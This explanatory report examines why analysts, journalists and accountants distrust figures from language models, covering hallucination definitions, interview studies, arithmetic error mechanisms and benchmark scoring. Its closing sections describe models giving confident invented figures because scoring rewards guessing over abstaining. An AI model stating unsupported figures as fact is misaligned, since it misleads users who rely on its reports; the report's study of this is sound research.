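# Why data practitioners distrust language-model output where exact figures matter, and how tolerance for error and bias shapes adoption

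## Exact data tasks and three ways a language model produces a figure

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly choosing the next token based on the text so far. A token can be a word, part of a word or a group of digits. Analysts, accountants, researchers and journalists use LLMs to clean data, write code, summarise documents and draft charts. Many of them will not pass on a figure from an LLM until they have checked it, partly because of how the LLM produces it.

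Take a small request. An analyst gives an LLM the table below and asks for the average order value.

| Order | Value |
|---|---|
| A | 100 |
| B | 50 |
| C | 150 |

The answer is 100, because the values add up to 300 and there are three orders. This is a deterministic task, meaning that the same input and the same rule must always give the same answer, whether a person or a machine does the work. Looking up the value of order B and copying a sentence word for word from a contract are also deterministic tasks. The answer depends on the rule as well as the data. If the customer later returned order C, two analysts might disagree about whether it still counts, but once they settle that, only one answer remains (100 with the order, 75 without it).

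### A formula and a language model at work

In a spreadsheet, the analyst would type =AVERAGE(B2:B4). The program reads the three cells, adds them, counts them and divides. It does this every time, so if someone corrects the 150 to 180, the result changes to 110. The formula stays in the cell, where a colleague can see which rows it covers.

An LLM instead takes in the table and the question as one string of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token, p(next token | all tokens so far). Software picks one, often with some randomness that the operator can adjust, and adds it to the string. The process repeats until the reply is complete. When the reply has reached "The average order value is", a good model gives "100" a very high probability. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the model added three numbers and divided by three, though the network may well have computed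 something equivalent. Many models also write out intermediate steps first, which helps.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the "autocomplete" picture explains little, since people also produce one word at a time. They attribute errors to fitting a model to the overall distribution of language, regardless of the order in which it writes. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten separate trials it answered two or three, although the correct answer is one. Newer models have replaced it, so the example shows how an exact task can go wrong but doesn't measure today's error rate.

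Excel now offers both methods in the same grid. Its COPILOT function sends a prompt, along with any cells the user names, to an LLM and puts the reply in the sheet. Microsoft's help page, *COPILOT Function*, recommends it for work where "deterministic accuracy is not required". The page directs users to SUM, AVERAGE and IF for anything that needs accuracy or reproducibility, and to XLOOKUP for lookups. *Introducing Excel's new COPILOT function*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, notes that numerical calculations are conspicuously absent from the recommended uses. ICAEW tested the function by asking for the states of Australia, and the list it returned included two territories.

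### Three routes to a figure

An LLM can write a figure directly, restate one from a document, or write code that other software runs to compute it. The reader may see the same "100" in all three cases but needs different things to check it in each.

In direct writing, the model generates the figure as text, by the process just described. *LYNX* (2026), a paper on systems that write analysis programs, calls this approach "LLM as engine". It attributes the approach's weakness to the lack of the execution guarantees that ordinary analytical software provides, and adds that it scales badly to large or linked tables. To check such a figure, the reader has to redo the calculation from the source rows and the rule. This takes seconds for three orders, but for thirty thousand the reader has to build the spreadsheet that the LLM was supposed to make unnecessary. Any working in the reply helps to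 locate a mistake, but it isn't a record of a calculation, because the model generated it in the same way as the answer.

Sometimes there are no source rows. Office Watch's *Excel’s Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands* repeated a test from social media with the formula =COPILOT("sum the numbers above"), which returned 15. The testers could not work out where the 15 came from. The likely explanation is that the model had no numbers to sum, because Microsoft's help page says the function has access only to the prompt and the cells the user passes to it, and this formula passed none. This was an early version of the function running on a small model, and a stronger model might have returned a request for the range. Still, the 15 would have looked like any other number in the sheet.

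When an LLM restates a figure, it copies a number from a report, a filing or a web page into a summary or an answer, without calculating anything. To check the figure, the reader needs the source passage, with enough context to show the period, the unit and what the number measures. Finding the same digits in the source is a weak check. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which a news article reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. The summary keeps the $2.1 billion but says the company exceeded expectations. Someone who searches the article for "2.1" will find it and may miss the error.

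The third route is code execution. The LLM writes a short program, such as `orders["value"].mean()`, and ordinary software runs it on the table. The arithmetic is as dependable as a spreadsheet's, but the program can still be wrong. For example, code that counts order C twice returns 112.50 with no error message. The reader needs to see the program, the data as the program loaded it and the raw output, and to confirm that the reply gives the number the software returned. This route is the easiest to audit for a reader who can read code.

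*Trusting your LLM* (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026) tested several models on 35 tasks using microdata from the American Community Survey, a large US household survey. With data access and code, ChatGPT 5.1, which is no longer current, got every causal-inference task right but not every population estimate. Accuracy on descriptive tasks ranged from 75 to 92 percent across models with the same access. Without code, the errors were often large enough to change a decision-maker's conclusion. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of code, because the models without code also had no data and could only reason or recall. The finding that models with code still got a fair share of routine questions wrong, even with the data loaded and ordinary software doing the arithmetic, generalizes better.

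*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by having models answer from the same table layouts both directly and by writing code. Across 59 questions, it measured how much worse each model did when a compact table became a wide one. With code, the drop was 13.9 percentage points smaller for Qwen Plus and 5.8 points smaller for both GPT-5 Mini and MiniMax-M2.5, though the interval for MiniMax-M2.5 just includes zero. The two modes also gave the models different response allowances, which may explain part of the difference. A smaller drop with code still makes sense, because a program selects a column by name however many other columns surround it, while a model that answers directly has to find the right cells in a longer string of tokens.

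Current products often mix the routes. An agent is an LLM that works through several steps on its own, using tools such as a code interpreter or a database. *SleuthBench* (2026), a test of statistical analysis, uses a typical setup in which the agent receives a question and a Python tool, inspects the table by running code, and revises its approach when the output or an error message suggests it should. *SleuthBench* keeps the table out of the prompt, citing work from 2024 that found LLMs alone unreliable even at looking up a cell. That evidence is old by now, but it still shaped a test built in September 2026. An agent of this kind may compute one figure with code, take a second from a document and write a third directly, in the same paragraph. Unless the product shows its steps, the reader cannot tell how each figure was produced.

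*SleuthBench* marks a numerical answer as correct if it falls within 5 percent of the reference, so for the three orders, any answer from 95 to 105 would pass. That tolerance is reasonable for testing whether a model has spotted a pattern in noisy data, but an accountant reconciling a ledger would reject a figure that was 5 percent off. A benchmark's accuracy score can therefore overstate how often a model gives the exact figure.

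### Hallucination, mistake and bias

A hallucination is content that an LLM presents as fact without support from its source or data. Suppose the reply to the analyst reads: "The average order value is 100, up from 90 last quarter." The 100 is right, but the table holds no earlier quarter, so the 90 is a hallucination even if it is true.

Researchers define hallucination differently. For Kalai and colleagues, hallucinations are plausible falsehoods, a special case of the errors that models make. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factual error and defines it as output that is inconsistent with the input or the training data. In one of its examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. After the 2024 Paris games that answer is out of date, but it matches what the model learned, so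 it does not count as a hallucination. The reverse case matters more for data work. A document in the prompt gives an absurd location for the 2024 games, and the model, asked what the document says, answers Paris, which is the true location but not the one in the document. An auditor who asked for the figure in a file would want that figure even if it were wrong, because an auditor's job is to find wrong figures.

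Liu and colleagues try to unify these definitions by requiring anyone who alleges a hallucination to first name a reference, such as a document, a database or the state of a program. An output hallucinates if it makes at least one claim that is false against that reference. This is useful, but it exposes an awkward case in which two references disagree. If faulty code returns 112.50 and the LLM reports 112.50, the claim matches the program's output but contradicts the table. The table is what matters to the analyst, while someone trying to repair the system would want to know that the model reported the output faithfully and the error came from the code.

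A model can make an ordinary mistake without saying anything false about the data. If an analyst asks for the average of three orders and the model replies "The three orders come to 300", the statement is correct but doesn't give the average. Liu and colleagues put such errors in a separate class, in which the model has the facts right but takes the wrong step. The distinction is hard to draw in practice, because a model that calls the same 300 an average has made a false claim about the table.

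Bias is error that leans in one direction, so it does not cancel out over many cases. A model that regularly drops the smallest order as an outlier would report 125 here. Its figures for other tables would also be too high, and so would a company's average of them over a hundred branches. A model that gave 95 once and 105 the next time would be unreliable but not biased. In writing about AI, "bias" often refers to slant concerning social groups or political views, which is one form of bias in this sense.

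### Tasks with many acceptable answers

Plenty of data work has no single right answer. An analyst who wants a name for a new product, or a rough sketch of a chart to show a client, can use any of several replies, and it does no harm if the reply is different the next day. Microsoft's examples for the COPILOT function include the prompt "Five ice cream flavors", product descriptions and summaries of customer feedback. Microsoft also lists sorting reviews into positive and negative, which falls between open-ended and exact work because most reviews have an obvious label but people disagree about the rest.

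In *Vibe Analysis*, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026) found a similar division among 18 data visualisation practitioners they interviewed in September and October 2025. The practitioners tended to use conventional charting tools to show specific details or make simple charts, and LLMs for work that was vaguer, more complex or heavier on text.

One job can combine both kinds of task, and people run into trouble when it does. One of the practitioners asked an LLM to shade certain US states on a map. It did well but left one out. Asked to add the missing state, it added the whole Eastern seaboard too, and after another correction it coloured in the Canadian provinces. The practitioner ended up placing dots on a map by hand, which looked worse but "was at least accurate". The colours and general look of a map are a matter of taste, but choosing the states is a lookup with one correct answer,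 and a model that does well on the design may still get the list wrong.

### What models can do in late 2026

None of this means that LLMs are poor at mathematics. They can average three orders, and one has helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that Alpöge found it with Claude, Anthropic's LLM.

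People who handle figures can learn from how mathematicians came to accept the proof. Alpöge published it in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of an argument, and it ran to about 17 million lines. One day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the files, and several independently written checkers had accepted the result. Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo and published the scripts so that others could repeat it. He is also drafting an account for human readers, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove, so for now it is much less complete than the machine check.

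Confidence in the proof thus rests on software separate from the LLM, much as confidence in an average rests on a formula that someone can rerun. The Lean and Mathlib communities also had to check that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the Riemann hypothesis and not a similar statement, so they compared it with a version that experts had already vetted. Similarly, even when a program runs without error, the analyst with the order table has to check that it averages the orders the question was about.

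## Reasons practitioners give for not relying on LLM figures

Analysts have no tool like the proof checker Lean to verify an ordinary chart or total. When researchers ask how they decide whether to believe an LLM, most describe considerable distrust and checks they devised themselves.

### Interviews with 18 visualisation practitioners

The fullest account comes from a study by Spivak and colleagues at Northeastern University, published in September 2026. They advertised a survey through the Data Visualization Society, an international community of people who design charts, and respondents could volunteer for an interview that paid a $30 gift card. The researchers chose 18 volunteers to cover a range of tasks and data needs. The group included 13 men, four women and one person who preferred not to give a gender, in eight countries. The interviews, held in September and October 2025, averaged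 28 minutes.

Seventeen of the 18 practitioners worried about errors. Eleven described hallucinations and six described inconsistency. Six said the models were poor at following charting conventions; one had asked for a temperature map and got high temperatures in blue and low ones in red. Four mentioned the time it took to correct or finish the LLM's output.

These numbers count the participants who brought up a subject in a half-hour conversation, so someone who didn't mention inconsistency may still have run into it. Spivak and colleagues warn against treating them as estimates for the profession. The participants had answered a survey about LLMs and then volunteered to talk more, so they weren't a random sample, and the interviews are better for identifying reasons than for estimating how common they are. Even if the sample had been random, six out of 18 would be consistent with a true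 share of about 16 to 56 percent, and eleven out of 18 with about 39 to 80 percent. Those ranges overlap, so it's unclear from the interviews which complaint is more widespread.

Most participants did not fully trust the models they used, and this affected what they shared. Four used LLM results only internally, ten shared them after changing or checking them, and four shared them openly. Participants named the following ways of checking results, about two each on average.

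| Check | Participants (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Looking for visible errors | 8 |
| Spot checks on a few data points | 5 |
| Checking descriptive statistics, such as the minimum and maximum | 5 |
| Running the code the LLM wrote | 4 |
| Comparing the output with the raw data | 3 |
| Asking the same LLM or another one to check or run tests | 3 |
| Reading through the code | 2 |
| Consulting a trusted outside source | 2 |
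| Asking for several chart types for the same task | 2 |
| Searching online | 1 |
| Asking the LLM for an explanation | 1 |

The most common check, which one participant called "the sniff test", catches only figures that look wrong. Running the code shows that it executes, but not that its figures are correct. Few of the practitioners described anything close to recomputing a figure from the source data.

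People may also check less than they say, or more. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), newcomers to charting voiced doubts about ChatGPT's output, yet the researchers saw only three attempts to verify data. Interviews can only capture errors that somebody noticed, so someone who relies on the sniff test will have few silent errors (plausible but wrong results with no error message) to report, however many there were. On the other hand, people remember spectacular failures. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of how often LLMs get things wrong.

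The participant with the sniff test also ended up finishing the map of US states by hand. This person's employer allowed only an internal Copilot, and a stronger model might have succeeded where it failed. Spivak and colleagues suspect that LLMs' lack of consistency and precision explains why only eight participants used them for finishing touches, while 17 used them to explore data and design charts.

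### Six different complaints

Practitioners who say they don't trust an LLM can have quite different concerns, and a more accurate model would address only some of them.

The bluntest complaint is that the model makes data up. "It starts inventing data, it starts adding data," one of the 18 practitioners said, adding that the result sounds really good. Another had seen an LLM generate data points that were not in the data. Invented data is fairly easy to catch when there is a source table. If the analyst supplied three orders and the chart shows four, the analyst can find the error by counting the rows.

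Inconsistent answers are a separate problem, because each answer may be defensible by itself. "Sometimes it gives different answers to the same question," one practitioner said, which made it hard to build reliable workflows. If a customer has returned order C, a model might count it in March and leave it out in April, moving the average from 100 to 75 although sales had not changed. *Investigating Interaction Modes and User Agency in Human-LLM Collaboration* (Guo, Mohanty and colleagues, 2024) reports the same complaint from a study in which nine data scientists at a multinational company tried two prototype tools built on GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers attributed the inconsistency to temperature, the setting for the randomness in choosing tokens. It reduced trust most among people who knew less about methods of analysis, perhaps because they could not tell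 which answer to prefer.

Third, practitioners complain about small errors in output that looks right. One of Spivak and colleagues' participants described analysis that "looks pretty much fine, but then it's slightly wrong". In this participant's experience, the cause was usually code that ran but grouped the data incorrectly or used a default setting the analyst would not have chosen.

People who build dashboards, the interactive charts that organisations use to monitor their business, have the same worry. For *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI*, Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts in 14 countries between November 2025 and August 2026. Half worked in universities, and the rest were consultants or worked in industry. Seven of the 16 said that AI-generated visuals look convincing but are hard to verify. A professor in China praised the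 visuals' style but said that "data fidelity is a big issue". A British consultant recalled a dashboard mock-up with a wrong performance indicator, which the LLM had written into the code as a fixed number. Such a number doesn't update when the data change, so even a correct one can become wrong. The consultant had seen another chart that looked correct but had its months in alphabetical order.

Dhanoa and colleagues did not test any of the systems. Their interviews took place over ten months, so the participants were not all talking about the same generation of models.

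Some practitioners object less to errors than to being unable to check for them. One of the 18 could trust a final result only after going through the code "line by line" to see whether its logic was sound, but someone who asks an LLM for a chart often gets it without the code. A better model would not resolve this complaint if the code stayed hidden. Vendors could partly resolve it by showing the code, even without improving the model, though this would do little for practitioners who work in Excel or Tableau and don't program.

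Another reason is that LLMs can misread what practitioners want. One practitioner, who works in a research lab, found it hard to explain to an LLM what a chart was for, and complained of it "misinterpreting every simple thing". A lab mate would already know the context. A data scientist in the study by Guo and colleagues said a model might take high values to mean "left" when in the company's data low values did. A new employee could make the same mistake, so the request is partly at fault, but a new employee would probably ask. Spivak and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of AI coding in which leading models responded to more than 63 percent of ambiguous requests without seeking clarification. Newer models may well ask for clarification more often.

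The last complaint is about effort, and it applies even when the answer is right. Another data scientist in the GPT-4 study liked how quickly the answer came but could not trust it "without actually redoing all the work myself", which would take a long time. Six of the dashboard experts said that an LLM's many candidate designs were laborious to evaluate. One wondered whether several hours of prompting, which had felt productive, had saved any time. Others said they did better work in the same number of hours. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study in which programmers spent 22.4 percent of their sessions thinking about and verifying an assistant's suggestions, a substantial share but well short of redoing everything. The complaint seems strongest where no quick check exists. An accountant can compare a total with the ledger in seconds, but the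 data scientists were investigating what causes faults on a production line, and a claim about that may take days to confirm.

### Journalists and accountants

For *This could save us months of work* (2025), Cifliku and Heuer interviewed eight experienced investigative journalists in Germany. Three warned about hallucinations. One of them also doubted that LLMs were much use in data analysis and feared that relying on them would weaken journalists' data skills. A fourth was not sure that an LLM could "interpret data in the way that humans do". The researchers found half of the journalists through a network for investigative reporters and most of the others through referrals, and people tend to refer colleagues who think as they do.

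In *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026), local reporters pointed out that journalists are accountable for their errors, and some criticised AI's lack of transparency. This accountability is a reason to check an LLM's output even if it is rarely wrong, because the reporter's name is on the story.

*Enabling finance insight*, published in July 2026 by the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants and Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand, reports the two bodies' survey of 1,600 finance professionals. Seventy-one percent said that finance professionals should be held responsible for the outputs of the AI tools they use.

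ACCA's press release *AI driving increased use of real-time data by accountants* (2026) reports that 93 percent of finance professionals "are concerned by the integrity and verifiability of AI-generated insights". In the survey itself, respondents rated a narrower concern, "relying on AI-generated insights that can't be independently verified". Ninety-three percent were at least moderately concerned, 67 percent were highly concerned, and only 9 percent felt well prepared to handle the problem.

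The wording implies that nobody can verify the insight. An accountant would presumably worry about relying on any unverifiable figure, including one from a colleague, so the 93 percent doesn't show how much of the concern is about AI. For comparison, just as many respondents to the same survey, 67 percent, were highly concerned about making significant decisions on incomplete or biased datasets, a problem much older than LLMs. The survey is good evidence that finance professionals want to be able to verify what they sign, but weaker evidence that they think AI output is usually wrong.

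The sample also leans towards the two bodies' home regions, with 23 percent of respondents from the UK, 23 percent from Oceania and 2 percent from North America. According to ACCA, 72 percent of respondents reported only basic generative AI skills or none, so many were probably judging tools they had used little. Those who rated their skills higher also felt better prepared to handle unverifiable output. Practice may teach people how to check, or confident people may rate themselves highly on both questions, and the self-ratings are not enough to establish which. One of the chart designers, who had plenty of practice, said, "experience tells me in general not to trust, so I always check."

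### Heavy use alongside distrust

Most of the interviewees use LLMs heavily. All 16 dashboard experts used them in some form, and 12 used them to build dashboards. Among the 18 practitioners, 17 used LLMs to design visualisations and 13 used them for data wrangling (cleaning and reshaping data). Fourteen said that LLMs made them more efficient. Even the lightest users relied on them for four kinds of task. These users included the person who gave up on the map, who still used an LLM to prepare data.

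All eight German journalists wrote scripts with generative AI, including the three who warned about hallucinations. Two of those three also valued LLMs for spotting patterns that people had overlooked. In finance, 51 percent of respondents in Singapore regularly used AI tools at work, according to a TechNode Global report on a separate ACCA survey in 2026.

The researchers behaved in much the same way. Dhanoa and colleagues used Claude to make their tables and support parts of their analysis, then reviewed all of its output. ACCA and CA ANZ used a Microsoft Copilot agent to help write a story illustrating the danger of over-reliance, in which accountants at an invented company stop checking an automated system.

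Heavy use doesn't prove trust, though. Five of the 18 practitioners felt they had to use AI, either because their employers told them to or because they would otherwise fall behind. Three of the dashboard experts said enthusiasm for LLMs came mostly from the people who buy and roll out the tools, and that dashboard builders were more sceptical. We also learn little from these studies about people who distrust LLMs enough to avoid them altogether, since such people seldom volunteer to be interviewed about using them.

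Practitioners keep some exact work for themselves, but not all of it. Of the 18, 13 used LLMs for at least some data cleaning, which is largely exact work, while five used them for statistical analysis or modelling. Some creative work was also kept from LLMs, as one participant refused to use them for ideas at all: "I don't want it to corrupt my brain." Eight would not use an LLM on sensitive data, which is more a privacy concern than an accuracy one.

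Which tasks people delegate to a language model seems to depend at least partly on whether they can check the result before using it. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes an agent that *The New York Times* built to search the official records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Its developers told reporters not to trust its statistical claims, and to treat its reports as fallible, verify findings against the cited documents and add their own reporting. Between 9 February and mid-June 2026, more than 100 journalists asked it 4,500 questions, and at least 20 of its written reports contributed to published articles. A reporter can check a finding by opening the cited document, but checking a count across the whole archive would mean doing the count again.

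## Figures the model writes without running a calculation

Suppose an analyst pastes a column of order values into a chat and asks for the total, and the model replies with only a number. Researchers know a fair amount about how models produce such numbers, mostly from small models whose internal activity they can record.

### Reading the column

Language models split numbers into tokens before processing them, and the split differs between models. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reports that Llama 3 treats a whole number of up to three digits as one token, while Qwen models treat each digit as a separate token. Longer numbers are awkward for a model that groups digits in threes from the left, because it receives 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7, but 12345678 as 123, 456 and 78, so the same digits stand for different powers of ten. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) cites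 a 2024 finding that GPT-4 was more accurate when separators made it group digits from the right.

Tokens also help explain why DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, since the model receives the word as D, EEP, SEE and K. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

The model then has to draw on the right cells. A formula goes down the column row by row, but an LLM has no such loop. For each token it writes, it runs once through a fixed stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-4B, a small open model). Attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens, has to pick out the relevant values from the rest of the prompt. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *The Shape of Addition* that attention gets diluted over a long text, which makes the model's internal estimates noisier.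 This would fit the lower accuracy that other researchers found on wide tables.

### Adding from the left

Someone adding on paper starts with the ones digit and carries to the left. An LLM writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to account for any carry before it has written the digits to its right.

To find out how a model copes with this, Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each a sum of three ten-digit numbers, and recorded the network's internal activity at each digit of the answer. The model seems to estimate the carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential, Φ. If r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on, then

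Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

and the true carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds column, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the answer, 651, starts with a 6. If 184 replaces 136, the tens add up to 19 and the units to 9, so Φ is 1.99. The carry is still 1 and the total is 699, but an estimate of Φ only 0.01 too high would make the carry 2 and the first digit a 7.

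Wen and colleagues treat the model's estimate as Φ plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The chance of a carry that is off by one is then roughly

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the fractional part of Φ and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Errors should be rare when Φ is midway between two whole numbers and common when it is close to one. The formula fitted the observed errors well (R² = 0.80) with σ at about 0.05. At that noise level it gives practically no risk for 1.51 and a risk of about 42 percent for 1.99. The model would probably do much better on a three-digit sum, because the noise estimate comes from ten-digit ones.

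Because the fit alone doesn't prove that the model works this way, Wen and colleagues also altered the internal activity directly, pushing it towards a higher or lower carry. The model's predicted digit changed accordingly, and a smaller push was enough when the activity was already near a boundary.

The model's internal activity often contained most of the information needed for the right digit. Wen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the column sum and the carry from that activity, and used them to overrule digits that didn't fit. This raised accuracy per digit from 86.26 to 89.56 percent. In a related test, combining a decoded column sum with the true carry gave 96.0 percent accuracy, while combining the true column sum with a decoded carry gave only 90.5 percent, so the decoded carry was less reliable.

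Multiplication seems to go wrong differently. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 multiplications and at most ten tokens for each answer, which left no room for intermediate steps. The best model got 60.8 percent right. Errors did not cluster where the carry formula predicts, and the formula fitted the results worse than a flat line did. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7 percent of the time, against 44.4 percent by chance. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not share this pattern. These results support the view in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) that a unified account of how LLMs do arithmetic is an open problem.

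The size of the errors matters more to an analyst than their pattern. Wrong answers from Qwen3.5-2B were off by 1.1 percent on average. If the average order value is 100 and the model writes 101.10, hardly anyone will notice. Bolton and colleagues connect these small errors to earlier evidence that models represent a number's approximate size separately from its exact digits.

### Larger models and written working

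Bie and colleagues, who work at Google, tested models that were or had been in consumer products, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models to add two numbers of equal length, from one to 100 digits, and to write only the answer, with 100 problems at each length. Every model without code execution got markedly worse as the numbers got longer, and most already had a noticeable error rate at 20 digits.

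Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One is getting a close carry wrong, either by carrying when a column adds up to 9 or by not carrying when it adds up to 10. Φ is just under or just over 1 in those columns, so the larger models appear to share Qwen3-4B's weak spot. Bie and colleagues found that close carries fail roughly independently. If each fails with probability p, a sum with n close carries is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 90 percent when p is 1 percent and n is 10.

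The other kind of error is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one had been shifted left or right. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o tended to be off by three digits and the Gemini models by one, which suggests that the error is related to how each model groups digits into tokens. An analyst is likely to spot a total eight times too large, but a failed carry is harder to see unless it affects one of the first digits.

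This test was harder than most office work because few ledgers contain 20-digit amounts, but easier because it never involved more than two numbers at a time. Wen and colleagues note that off-by-one errors become more frequent as the list of numbers to add gets longer, and a ledger column may have hundreds.

Writing out the steps gives the network more passes through its layers, which usually helps, but it can take many tokens. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), ordinary base 10 addition took an average of 2,702 tokens. Correct steps also don't guarantee a correct total. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79 and wrote the correct partial products, 558 and 4340, but added them to get 4858 instead of 4898. After further training, the model got the total right.

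More recent models do much better. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check last updated in June 2026, tests each model five times on each of seven multiplications, ranging from 12 × 12 to a pair of nine-digit numbers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite only 10, so not all recent models are reliable at this. Seven multiplications are too few to establish an error rate, and none of them involves finding values in a table. Still, the failures of older models are not a good reason to assume that a leading model will fail at long multiplication.

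Many products avoid the problem by running code. Bolton and colleagues say that production models often use tools for larger calculations, but they don't say how often, and there seems to be no public count of how many products do so by default. In Bie and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was far more accurate than the other models. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. Tools may not be enough on longer jobs. In WPP's *A 50-line python function outperformed every frontier LLM*, models including Claude Opus 4.6 had to apply up to 10,000 numerical rules in sequence, with and without tools. The better of the two set-ups reached 62.7 percent.

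### A figure when the data is missing

All of these errors start from numbers in the model's input, but an LLM may also give a figure when it has none. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

They trace this to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to match the distribution of a huge body of text. The text teaches it that a date follows "birthday is", but if a particular birthday never appears, nothing in the text favours the right date over the other 364. To make this precise, they compare writing with an easier task, telling valid statements from errors in an even mix of the two. Any LLM can do this second task after a fashion, by accepting the statements to which it gives a high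 enough probability. They prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the data, and pretraining tends to make it small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, so a model that can't recognise the right date must often write a wrong one.

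In a simplified setting, a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. It should make few errors on capital cities, which appear often. A small company's revenue in a particular quarter presumably appears rarely, so the model is more likely to get it wrong.

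Mathematica's test on US census microdata included a condition in which models answered without data or code. The tasks called for survey weights, which record how many people each respondent stands for, so a model could not calculate an estimate without the data. Nigenda and colleagues therefore used this condition mainly to check whether the answers had leaked into the training text. The large errors suggest that most had not. They also show that an analyst who asks for a statistic without attaching the file risks getting a very inaccurate figure.

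Dallas Dotter and Camille Shao, who wrote the framework paper behind Nigenda and colleagues' article, attribute the models' higher accuracy to having data access and code together. In its summaries of the work, Mathematica calls the errors made without them large but does not give their size. Among models that had both, accuracy varied more on causal tasks than on descriptive ones. Poorly labelled variables and thin documentation made every model perform worse.

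### Whether scoring rewards guessing

Pretraining explains why a model can produce a wrong figure. "I don't know" is an easy phrase to learn, but developers still haven't trained models to stop producing such figures. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the tests that developers use to compare models.

Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score even when p is 1 percent. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

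Deducting points for wrong answers changes when a model should guess. With a penalty of L points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50 percent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 above 90 percent. (The 2025 preprint misprints the middle penalty as 2.) Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being right about last quarter's average order value. With no penalty, it should guess, because the expected score is 0.3 points. With a penalty of 3, the expected score falls to 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 points, so the model should answer "I don't know".

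Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since published the argument in *Nature*, with more evidence, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy.

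*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also tested a simple remedy on four models that were at the frontier in late 2025. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The table gives the results as percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the paper's scores and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

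| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with remedy | Wrong, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

For every hundred questions, the remedy removed about 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers and seven of its correct ones. Most analysts would accept that trade, but GPT-5 would rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

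Kalai and colleagues propose stating the marking scheme in the question. When they did this, the models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models would have scored higher by never answering, unless they used the remedy. An analyst who tells a model that a wrong figure carries a penalty can therefore expect some extra caution, but probably too little.

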